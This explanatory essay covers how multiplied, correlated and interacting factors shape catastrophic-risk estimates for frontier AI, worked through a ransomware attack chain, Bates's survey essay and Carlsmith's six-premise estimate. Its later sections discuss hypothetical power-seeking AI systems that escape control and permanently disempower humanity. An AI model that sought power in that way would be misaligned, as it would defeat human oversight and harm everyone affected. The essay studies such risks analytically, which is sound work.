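# How interacting factors shape catastrophic-risk estimates for frontier AI, and why they are hard to measure

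## What are a risk chain, compounding and an interaction effect?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers, AI companies and governments worry that such systems could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone engineer a pandemic or by escaping human control. No AI-caused catastrophe is on record, so analysts cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. Instead, they describe a scenario, break it into steps, assign a number to each and multiply the numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this risk modelling. It combines scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, with risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

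### A ransomware attack in numbers

Ransomware is far from a catastrophe, but it is common enough to leave some data, and the arithmetic is the same. A criminal crew breaks into a company's network, copies its files, encrypts the originals and demands money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report from the research organisation SaferAI, work out the yearly harm from one narrow version: crews of about ten people who attack firms of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet. The formula is

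expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

and their best guesses for a world without AI give

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Each of the four terms is a factor, meaning one quantity in a risk model. "Expected" means the long-run average. The first three factors multiply to 128 successful attacks a year. In a catastrophe scenario, the same three might multiply to 0.001 successful attacks a year, and a number that small is nearly equal to the probability of at least one success in the year.

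*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats actors and attempts as two factors rather than one because AI could both draw in new attackers and let each existing attacker work faster. Separating them also makes it easier for an expert to judge each one.

The 6.4% is itself a product. The crew has to get through nine uncertain steps, and a failure at any of them ends the attack:

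| What the crew must do | Chance, given success so far |
|---|---|
| Break in through the exposed software | 60% |
| Run its own code on the machine | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Map the network and find files and backups | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect sensitive data | 90% |
| Keep a channel open to its tools inside | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% |
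| All nine | 6.4% |

A risk chain is a sequence like this one, in which every step or condition must hold for a given harm to occur. Each step here has at least an even chance of success, but the whole attack succeeds only about one time in sixteen.

The heading of the right-hand column matters. The 65% for spreading to other machines is the chance for a crew that already has administrator rights, and a crew without them would do much worse. The chance of one event given that another has happened is a conditional probability, written P(B | A). For a chain of n steps the rule is

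P(all succeed) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

This rule is exact no matter how the steps are connected. The result is wrong when someone uses the wrong numbers, such as the success rate among all intruders instead of the rate among those who reached that step.

The $102 million is a baseline, which is the value of a factor, or of the whole risk, when no AI is used. Murray and colleagues also count as a baseline a world where attackers have AI but get negligible help from it. Uplift is the change that comes from access to an AI system. The SaferAI papers measure it in two ways. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, while "marginal risk" is the amount of risk that AI adds. Scenarios in which the AI system itself escapes control are hard to measure this way because there is no version without AI to compare them with.

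Suppose AI doubles all four factors, so that 20 crews each make 400 attempts, 12.8% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1.6 million. Each change looks modest on its own, but together they multiply the risk by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, to about $1.6 billion a year. Compounding is this growth of changes and errors when factors are multiplied together.

Compounding also happens along the chain. If AI raises each of the nine steps by a tenth of its value, so that 60% becomes 66% and 90% becomes 99%, the chance of success goes from 6.4% to 15%. Errors compound too. An analyst who sets each of the four factors at twice its true value reports 16 times the true risk, though if two are doubled and two are halved, the errors cancel and the answer is right by luck.

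### Dependence, shared error and feedback

The parts of such a model can be linked in four separate ways: dependence, shared error, feedback and interaction effects. It is easy to call all of these "interactions", but they have different causes, and an analyst who has accounted for one may not have accounted for the others.

Dependence means that one event in the world makes another more or less likely. Suppose that each of two steps succeeds in half of all attacks. If the steps are independent, both succeed in 25% of attacks. If skilled crews always complete both steps and unskilled crews never complete either, both succeed in 50%. Skill is then a common cause, a single condition that changes several steps or safeguards at once. Murray and colleagues use skill as their example in their methodology paper. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook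 such links.

Whole factors can also be correlated. Suppose one crew makes 300 attempts a year and succeeds in 10% of them, while another makes 100 and succeeds in 2%. They average 200 attempts and a 6% success rate, which would give 24 successes for the two crews. The actual total is 30 + 2 = 32. Multiplying the averages misses a quarter of the successful attacks because the crew that makes more attempts also succeeds more often.

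Shared error occurs when people base their estimates of several factors on the same mistaken assumption, which pushes those estimates in the same direction. Much of the input to AI risk models comes from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numbers and uncertainty ranges from experts. An expert who wrongly believes that small firms never monitor their networks will overestimate an attacker's chances of spreading through the network, collecting data and copying it out, even if these three steps succeed or fail independently in real attacks.

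Errors in linked estimates can also cancel. Murray and colleagues calculated one of the figures behind the 200 attempts from an assumed success rate. They took three to four successful attacks per person per year, divided by a success rate of about 10%, and scaled up to a crew of ten, which gave 350 attempts. If the true success rate is half as high, the same evidence implies twice as many attempts, so the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate stays the same.

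Feedback occurs when an outcome changes the factors that produced it. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues raise the possibility that when more attacks succeed, the crime pays better and more criminals take it up. If AI doubles the chance of success and the number of criminals then grows by half in response, the risk triples, but an estimate based only on the chance of success would show it doubling. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues list the link between the chance of success and the number of actors among the things they do not measure.

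Feedback can also lower risk, since victims patch their software and police make arrests. It can also change the steps in the chain. The ransomware group Clop used to both encrypt and steal files, but now increasingly just steals them. A nine-step table that ends in encryption would therefore describe fewer of its attacks each year.

### Interaction effects depend on the scale

An interaction effect is the case where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Does AI help experts more than novices, for instance? The answer can change with what one means by "more". The numbers here are invented:

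| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 2% | 2 | 1 point |
| Experts | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10 points |

AI doubles everyone's chance of success, so there is no interaction when its effect is measured as a ratio, and an analyst can state that effect without knowing who is using the AI. The interaction is large when the effect is measured as a difference, because an expert's chance of success rises by ten times as many percentage points as a novice's.

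*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, a paper on trials that test two treatments at once, gives a formula for each scale. Write p₁₁ for the success rate with both AI and expertise, p₁₀ for AI without expertise, p₀₁ for expertise without AI, and p₀₀ for neither. On the difference scale the interaction is

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ = 20 − 2 − 10 + 1 = 9 percentage points,

where zero would mean no interaction. On the ratio scale it is

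(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁) = (20 × 1) / (2 × 10) = 1,

where one means no interaction.

An effect can also be equal across groups when measured as a difference but unequal when measured as a ratio. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) gives an example in which a treatment raises the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the ratios are 2 and 1.33.

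Could a careful analyst find a case with no interaction on either scale? Only a trivial one. If both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out. The algebra is short. No interaction in differences requires p₁₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₁ − p₀₀. No interaction in ratios requires p₁₁ = p₁₀ × p₀₁ / p₀₀. Set the two equal, rearrange, and what remains is

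(p₁₀ − p₀₀) × (p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0,

so either AI or expertise has no effect at all when it acts alone. A bare claim that two factors "interact", with no scale attached, therefore carries very little information.

Comparing ratios instead of differences can even change which group appears to gain more from AI. Suppose that AI lifts novices from 1% to 3% and leaves the other numbers as they are. The novices' figure triples while the professionals' doubles, but novices gain only 2 percentage points and professionals gain 10. People could therefore cite the same table to claim either that AI mostly helps novices or that it mostly helps professionals.

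Whether to use differences or ratios depends on the purpose. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends differences for public-health purposes and ratios for theories in which causes act in successive stages. Bulbulia also recommends differences for most policy questions, and *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* cites guidelines that recommend reporting both.

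Estimates of AI risk also need both ratios and differences. A risk chain is a series of stages, so it is natural to model it with ratios. But harm is measured in dollars and lives, and where to put safeguards depends on how much harm AI adds. That total can't be calculated from the ratio or the difference per attempt alone, because it also depends on the number of attempts. In the original table, AI adds 10 successes per thousand attempts by novices and 100 per thousand by experts. If novices make 20,000 attempts and experts make 1,000, novices still account for more of the added harm, with 200 extra successes against the experts' 100.

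How much of the 16-fold rise in the ransomware example comes from interaction depends on the same choice of scale. In dollars, doubling any one factor alone adds $102 million a year, so four separate doublings would add about $410 million. Doubling all four together adds about $1,536 million. The remaining $1,126 million, or 73% of the increase, appears only because the factors rise together. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so each doubling contributes log 2 and the four contributions account for the whole increase. Murray and colleagues use this scale to divide the effect of AI among their factors.

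### Randomness and ignorance

Some uncertainty is randomness, like the result of a single coin toss, and some is ignorance, like not knowing whether the coin is fair. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) gives this example. More data can reduce ignorance but cannot remove randomness, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains. Murray and colleagues' best guess for the number of ransomware crews is 10, with a range from 1 to 40. There is a definite number of crews, so the width of that range reflects ignorance.

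Estimates of how often a common event happens improve as cases accumulate. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) points out that establishing the frequency of a rare event takes a long record, and that an event that has never happened has no record of occurrences. Fifty years without a given catastrophe would have a 95% probability if its yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, and a 61% probability if the chance were 1 in 100. Such a record therefore barely helps to choose between the two estimates, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

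Touzet and colleagues describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely ignorance, partly because historical data is lacking and partly because developers cannot predict a system's behavior from its internals. Some of that ignorance is about the values of the factors. The rest is structural uncertainty, or doubt about which factors and links belong in the model, and an expert's range around a single number does not cover it.

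## How does multiplying uncertain factors widen a risk estimate?

Analysts usually express uncertainty about a factor as a range, like the 1 to 40 ransomware crews above. Multiplying all the low ends, and then all the high ends, gives a range for the case where every estimate is wrong in the same direction. Independent errors rarely do this. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly offset each other. The width of the final range therefore depends on how uncertain each factor is and how much the factors' errors are shared.

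### Adding variances on the log scale

A risk estimate might multiply six factors, each with an error factor of 3. This means each factor has a 90% chance of lying between its median divided by 3 and its median multiplied by 3. If the median is 30, for example, that range is 10 to 90.

Suppose also that each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. This assumption works well for counts, dollar losses and small probabilities, but poorly for large probabilities, because they cannot exceed 100%. A step with a median probability of 60%, for example, cannot turn out to be three times as likely.

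Logarithms turn the product Y into a sum:

log Y = log X₁ + log X₂ + … + log X₆

The spread of a sum is easy to calculate. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, σ. When the terms of a sum are independent, their variances simply add. When they are correlated, every pair contributes something extra. If the log of each factor has standard deviation σ, and each pair of logs has correlation ρ, then for n factors

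variance of log Y = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

If ρ = 0, the errors are unrelated, and if ρ = 1, every estimate is off by the same ratio. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair appears twice in the formula, so the extra term is 30ρσ².

A 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the median on the log scale, for each factor and for the product alike. The product's standard deviation is √(6 + 30ρ) times that of a single factor, so its error factor is

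3^√(6 + 30ρ)

The last column below applies this to an invented scenario with a median of one catastrophe per 10,000 years.

| Correlation ρ | Error factor of the product | 90% interval for the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 680 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 1 in 270,000 to 1 in 370 |
| 0.5 | 154 | 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 65 |
| 1 | 729 | 1 in 7.3 million to 1 in 14 |

Even in the first row, where the errors are independent and partly cancel, the top of the interval is more than 200 times the bottom. In the last row, no errors cancel, so the result is the full product, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3.

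Nobody has measured ρ for the factors in an AI risk model, yet it affects the width of the estimate more than the uncertainty in any single factor does. If the six factors are independent, their product has an error factor of 15. Learning the exact value of one factor lowers that to 12. If one factor is instead twice as uncertain as assumed, with an error factor of 6 rather than 3, the product's error factor rises to 21. A correlation of only 0.1 between the factors raises it from 15 to 27. To widen the estimate as much as a correlation of 0.5 does, a single factor's error factor would have to grow from 3 to 81.

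Real pairs of factors won't all have the same correlation. Some correlations will be negative, as between the success rate that SaferAI's researchers assumed for ransomware attacks and the number of attempts they calculated from it. When the factors are equally uncertain, the formula requires only the average correlation across all pairs, but there can be many pairs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that five factors make ten pairs and ten factors make 45. It also states that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

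When the estimates share error, learning the exact value of one factor also improves the estimates of the other five, because the analyst can see how wrong the first estimate was and adjust the rest. At ρ = 0.5, this cuts the product's error factor from 154 to 26. It only works if the analyst knows roughly how strongly the errors are correlated.

### Do interactions dominate the uncertainty?

A stronger claim is that interactions between factors account for most of the uncertainty in a risk estimate. One can test this with Sobol's variance decomposition, a standard method that splits the variance of a model's output into a share for each factor alone and a share for each combination of factors.

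Suppose two factors are each 1 or 3, depending on separate coin tosses. Their product is 1, 3, 3 or 9, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 9. The product averages 2 when the first factor is 1, and 6 when it is 3. Both averages are 2 away from the overall mean, so the first factor alone explains a variance of 2² = 4. The second factor explains another 4. The remaining 1, or 11% of the variance, comes from the interaction between the factors. Adding their separate effects when both are high would give 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, but the product is 9.

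*A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) states the general rule. Any model with independent inputs and a finite variance can be written as a sum of terms, one for each set A of inputs, and the variances of these terms add up to the variance of the output:

Var f(X) = Σ Var s_A(X_A)

Dividing each term's variance by the total gives its share.

For a product of independent lognormal factors, the shares have a simple form. Let c be a factor's standard deviation divided by its mean. With an error factor of 3, c² = exp(σ²) − 1 = 0.56. Measured in units of the squared mean, the variance of the six-factor product is

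(1 + c²)⁶ − 1 = 13.5

Individually, the six factors contribute 6c² = 3.4 of this variance, or 25%. Combinations of factors contribute the other 75%: pairs account for 35%, triples for 26%, and larger groups for 14%.

The log of the product is the sum of the logs of the six factors, so on the log scale each factor accounts for a sixth of the variance and interactions account for none. Interactions therefore dominate in this model when the outcome is measured in dollars or deaths, but not when it is measured in orders of magnitude.

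The share of variance that comes from interactions also depends on how wide the factors' ranges are. With six independent factors and an error factor of 1.5 each, interactions account for only 15% of the variance on the original scale. At an error factor of 2 they account for 39%, and at 10 they account for more than 99.9%. Catastrophe models tend to have wide ranges, so applying Sobol's method to their raw output will probably attribute most of the variance to interactions.

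The six factors in the example are independent, so the 75% comes from multiplication alone and is not a finding about the world. An error in the number of attacks changes the risk estimate more when each attack is likely to succeed. The table of novices and experts showed the same interaction on the difference scale.

Variance may also be a poor measure of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed, as the paper for the software package *sensobol* (2021) warns. In the six-factor example, the highest 5% of outcomes produce about 95% of the variance, so the Sobol shares mostly describe those outcomes.

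The problem of scale also arises in other fields. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a groundwater paper, notes that Sobol shares change when the analyst takes the log of the output. *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), on nanoparticle design, reports a case in which taking logs nearly removed the interactions. But an analyst who takes logs still has to work out what the results mean for the original quantity, as *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments* (Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues, 2014) points out. For example, a government that wants to know how many deaths to expect can't use an answer that applies only to the logarithm of deaths.

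Sobol's method is also limited because its split into separate shares holds only if the inputs are independent, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) explains. The method assumes that ρ is zero, so it cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from ρ.

### When one factor dominates

If one of the six factors has an error factor of 1,000 and the other five stay at 3, the product has an error factor of about 1,500, assuming the errors are independent. The most uncertain factor alone would give 1,000. It accounts for 89% of the variance on the log scale, so better estimates of the other five would hardly narrow the risk estimate.

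On the original scale, however, the wide factor alone explains only 11% of the variance, and combinations of factors explain nearly all the rest. Nearly all of that remaining variance comes from combinations that include the wide factor, so the 11% figure can understate its influence. Analysts catch this by computing a total index, which adds a factor's own share to the shares of every combination that includes it. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that a large gap between a factor's own share and its total index indicates strong interactions. Here the wide factor's total index is close to 100%, so learning the other five factors exactly would leave almost all of the variance in place.

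For example, astronomers use the Drake equation to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises, and how long a civilisation lasts. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) replaced the usual single guess for each factor with a probability distribution. Most of their factors span a few orders of magnitude. For the rate at which life arises, they used a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, on the grounds that science barely constrains it.

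"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" found a 52% chance that the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is below one when all seven factors are uncertain. With six of the factors fixed at the most optimistic values in the literature, the chance was still 41%, so uncertainty about the remaining factor accounted for most of the result.

AI risk models may or may not contain a single factor that dominates the uncertainty. SaferAI's researchers found that all four factors in their nine cyber models contribute similarly to the uncertainty, though their measure differed from Sobol's. Records of past cybercrime help to narrow each factor's range. In a scenario with no precedent, one step could easily be as uncertain, relative to the others, as the origin of life is in the Drake equation.

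### Why the mean lies above the median

A range that extends by the same factor above and below the median extends further above it in absolute terms. Suppose the median is 1 and the true value is equally likely to be 15 times higher or 15 times lower. The two possible values, 15 and about 0.07, average about 7.5. The average is well above the median because the higher value is 14 above it, while the lower value can't be more than 1 below it, however large the factor.

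For a lognormal quantity the rule is

mean = median × exp(v / 2)

where v is the variance of the log. In the six-factor example, the mean is 3.8 times the median if the errors are independent, 108 times the median if ρ = 0.5, and about 3,070 times if the errors are fully shared. The median is the same in all three cases. Two analysts could agree on the median and the range of every factor, and still report expected harms that differ by a factor of 800 because they disagree about a correlation.

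The mean also depends heavily on rare, high outcomes. With independent errors, the highest 5% of outcomes account for half of it. In the scenario with a median of one catastrophe per 10,000 years and errors correlated at ρ = 0.5, the mean is about one per 92 years, but roughly half of it comes from a 0.1% chance that the true rate exceeds one catastrophe a year. Such a rate is implausible, so the analyst should cap the distribution, but the mean then depends on the chosen cap.

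The gap between the mean and the median is far larger in the astronomy paper, where Sandberg and colleagues calculated a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy and a median of 0.32.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simplified case to show how uncertainty affects a product. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star, or an average of 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. If that figure were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Including the uncertainty raises that chance to 21%.

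The average number of inhabited stars is 100 in both versions, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means, however uncertain the factors are. Uncertainty lowers the number in a typical galaxy and raises it greatly in a few.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 Alex Bates applied this method to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bates wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI is invented, and it said that a figure as low as 3% would be a major change.

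Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six conditions, adapted from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, that must all hold for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. The average answers for the six conditions ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%.

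Bates then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, the simulation picked an answer to each of the six questions, possibly from different respondents, and multiplied the six answers. About 51% of these forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or more. Low answers can lower the product more than high answers can raise it, because no probability can exceed 100%. For example, six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% only increases it to 1.3%.

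Bates concluded from this that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The headline figure was 1.6%. Bates acknowledged that such striking results hold only under quite specific structural assumptions, above all that a catastrophe requires every one of a series of conditions to come true. Some commenters thought that this assumption determined the result in advance, since a model with several separate routes to catastrophe would raise the estimate instead of lowering it.

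The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, computed by converting each forecast to odds, averaging the logarithms of the odds, and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 forecasts is about 9.6%. In reply to a commenter, Bates also multiplied the ordinary means of the six sets of answers and got 9.7%, nearly the same, as expected for independent factors. So including the uncertainty did not lower the ordinary mean. It produced many low forecasts, and the geometric mean is lower because it gives those more weight.

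Several commenters argued that the geometric mean of odds was the wrong average for the purpose. One proposed a game with two coins, which the player wins only if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and a sensible player bets as if it were 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss then earns $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about a 9% chance of winning, which would lead the player to turn the bet down.

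Bates replied that either average could be defended, that the preference for the geometric mean was weak, and that the distribution mattered more than any single number. Others defended the geometric mean by pointing out that it has performed well in tests that pool several people's forecasts. That argument is fair if the 5,000 numbers are opinions. But Bates also treats them as possible worlds, each with its own level of risk, and in that case the overall probability has to be the ordinary mean.

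A more serious objection is that the method treats each person's answers as independent. Suppose, as one commenter did, that Aida gives each of the six conditions a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each one 99%. Multiplying the six answers gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, and the average of those totals is 47%. Drawing each answer at random from one of the two people instead gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every synthetic forecast includes some of Aida's low numbers. Yet Aida and Bjorn probably disagree for one underlying reason that affects all six answers, so the error is shared across them.

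Bates called this the strongest argument against the method and said that any critical flaw in the essay would probably be found here. But the survey answers were only modestly correlated, Bates replied, and most of the correlation involved a single question. Another commenter suggested a direct check, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the mixed forecasts. Bates did so:

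| | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Missing answers account for a little of the difference between the rows. Bates judged that mixing the answers might have lowered the result by about half, and that this was tolerable when the uncertainty already spans an order of magnitude. It may be tolerable for the claim that low-risk worlds are common, but the effect is large for expected harm, since modest correlations nearly doubled the ordinary mean.

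The headline estimate is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When a commenter asked about outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Bates defended the focus on distributions with the example of a house that may have faulty wiring. A buyer hears that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and all others a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell the house or save money on insurance.

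The example works because the builder knows that there are two kinds of house. The survey provides no comparable information because it asked for only one number per question. A respondent who thinks survival is a pure coin toss and one who thinks the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless could both have answered 50%. The spread of the 5,000 forecasts therefore measures how much 42 people disagree, and Bates called the step from their answers to the actual risk the weakest part of the argument.

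## What happens to the estimate when the steps depend on one another?

Even an analyst who knows exactly how likely each step is overall can badly misjudge how likely the steps are to happen together. To use the chain rule, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of each step given that all the earlier steps in the risk chain succeeded. Often the analyst has only the overall probability of each step, which is enough to find a range for the chance that every step succeeds but not its exact value.

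### The lowest and highest possible values

For n steps with overall probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the range is

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These limits are the Fréchet bounds, which Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935. The upper bound holds because a chain can't succeed more often than its least likely step. The lower bound comes from adding the steps' failure rates. If one step fails 10% of the time and another 20%, one or both fail at most 30% of the time, so both succeed at least 70% of the time.

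For a chain of five equally likely steps, the bounds are:

| Overall chance of each step | Lowest chance of all five | If independent | Highest chance of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 50% | 0% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

In the middle row, the chance that all five steps succeed is 3.1% if the steps are independent. It is 50% if a single coin toss settles all five, and zero if, for example, the second step can succeed only where the first has failed. Many other values are also consistent with the same five step probabilities.

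Dependence between steps matters little when every step is nearly certain, but a great deal when the steps are unlikely. In the bottom row, the highest possible value is 100 million times the value under independence. Assuming independence for a chain of unlikely steps therefore gives almost the lowest risk consistent with the steps' individual probabilities.

### A hidden common condition

Real steps seldom move in perfect lockstep, but much weaker links can still change the answer. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and in the other half each has a 10% chance. The difference might be whether the people defending against the harm are careless or alert. Within each kind of world the steps are independent. Each step still has an overall chance of 50%, but the chance that all five succeed is

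½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

This is more than nine times the 3.1% that comes from multiplying 50% by itself five times. The chain rule gives the same 30% if the analyst updates after every step:

| Step | Chance that defenders are careless, given success so far | Chance that this step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

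The first success is strong evidence that the defenders are careless, which raises the odds of every later step. An expert who answers "50%" to each of the five questions has given the correct overall rates, but multiplying them gives the wrong probability that all five steps succeed.

Dependence can also make the whole chain less likely. Suppose that in half of all worlds, the first two steps each have a 90% chance of happening and the other three each have a 10% chance, while in the other half these chances are reversed. Each step again averages 50%, but all five happen only 0.4% of the time. In AI scenarios, an early accident might have this effect if it frightens governments into acting before a larger one. An analyst therefore has to know whether a link makes the chain more or less likely before correcting for it.

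### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

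| What must hold by 2070 | Chance, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
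| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to above 10%, without replacing the six figures in the report. He described his numbers as unstable. High-end guesses for every premise gave about 40%, and his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

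Each of the six percentages is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so by the chain rule their product is exactly the probability that all six premises hold. If they were overall rates instead, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 40%, by the Fréchet bounds. A critic can therefore object only that the conditional numbers are wrong, or that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

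Carlsmith seems to have taken the conditions seriously. He explains that the fourth premise becomes much more likely once the second and third hold, because developers are then probably building dangerous systems that they are tempted to release. In a shorter version of the argument, he drops the premise about incentives and gives the premise about difficulty 35% instead of 40%, reasoning that it is harder for a dangerous system to look attractive enough to deploy without strong incentives.

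The shorter version has three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Carlsmith had tried to keep his probabilities consistent between versions and acknowledged that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making almost any event look improbable by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them. He sees two main errors. People don't fully condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages, because they don't realise how much they would have to change their minds if several doubtful stages had already come true. They also overlook ways the event could happen without passing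 through every stage.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes the first error worse. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and an analyst splits it into 20 stages. The stage probabilities must average about 99.5% for their product to equal 90%. An analyst who never gives any stage more than 95% will report 36% at most.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applies this criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the topic, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

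If answers to each premise are pulled towards 50%, an estimate with n premises is pulled towards 1 in 2ⁿ, so Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise versions should differ. They agree, and his answers are not all close to 50%, which suggests that this pull doesn't explain his estimate. But he had adjusted the two versions to match, so their agreement can't settle the question.

Soares also tested himself. On the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. On the six-premise version he chose new numbers quickly and got 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he, too, had failed to condition fully. This is one person's rough exercise, but it gives some idea of the size of the effect. Doubling the number of premises lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, while his estimate differs from Carlsmith's by more than 70.

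Most of that difference comes from the premises themselves. In the three-premise version, Soares's estimate is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the arrival of APS systems, 2.7 times for the difficulty of making them safe, and 4.75 times for the claim that they would then disempower humanity. These ratios multiply to about 17. With the argument split into premises, we can at least see where the two men disagree.

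### What should count as a link?

The two men also disagree about why the premises would be connected. Soares argues that if the first one or two surprising premises come true, some underlying force probably links them all, so the later ones should become very likely. His example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and gave him a very low chance of winning it. Trump's win doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since unlikely events do happen, but a candidate who is unusually good at campaigning has an advantage at every stage, and early success is evidence of that skill.

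Soares goes further and says that the later probabilities should become so extreme that adding stages cannot lower the total. That is true when the earlier stages already imply the later ones, but not always when the stages only depend on a shared condition. In the example with careless defenders, the chance of each new step levels off at 90%, so a sixth step would still reduce the total by a tenth.

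In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepted the general point and suggested three conditions that might play this role: a very fast rise in AI capabilities, incompetence across society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general. But he saw no obvious link in the world between how hard it is to make AI safe, when powerful AI arrives, and how well society responds. He thought the most plausible link was in what people know.

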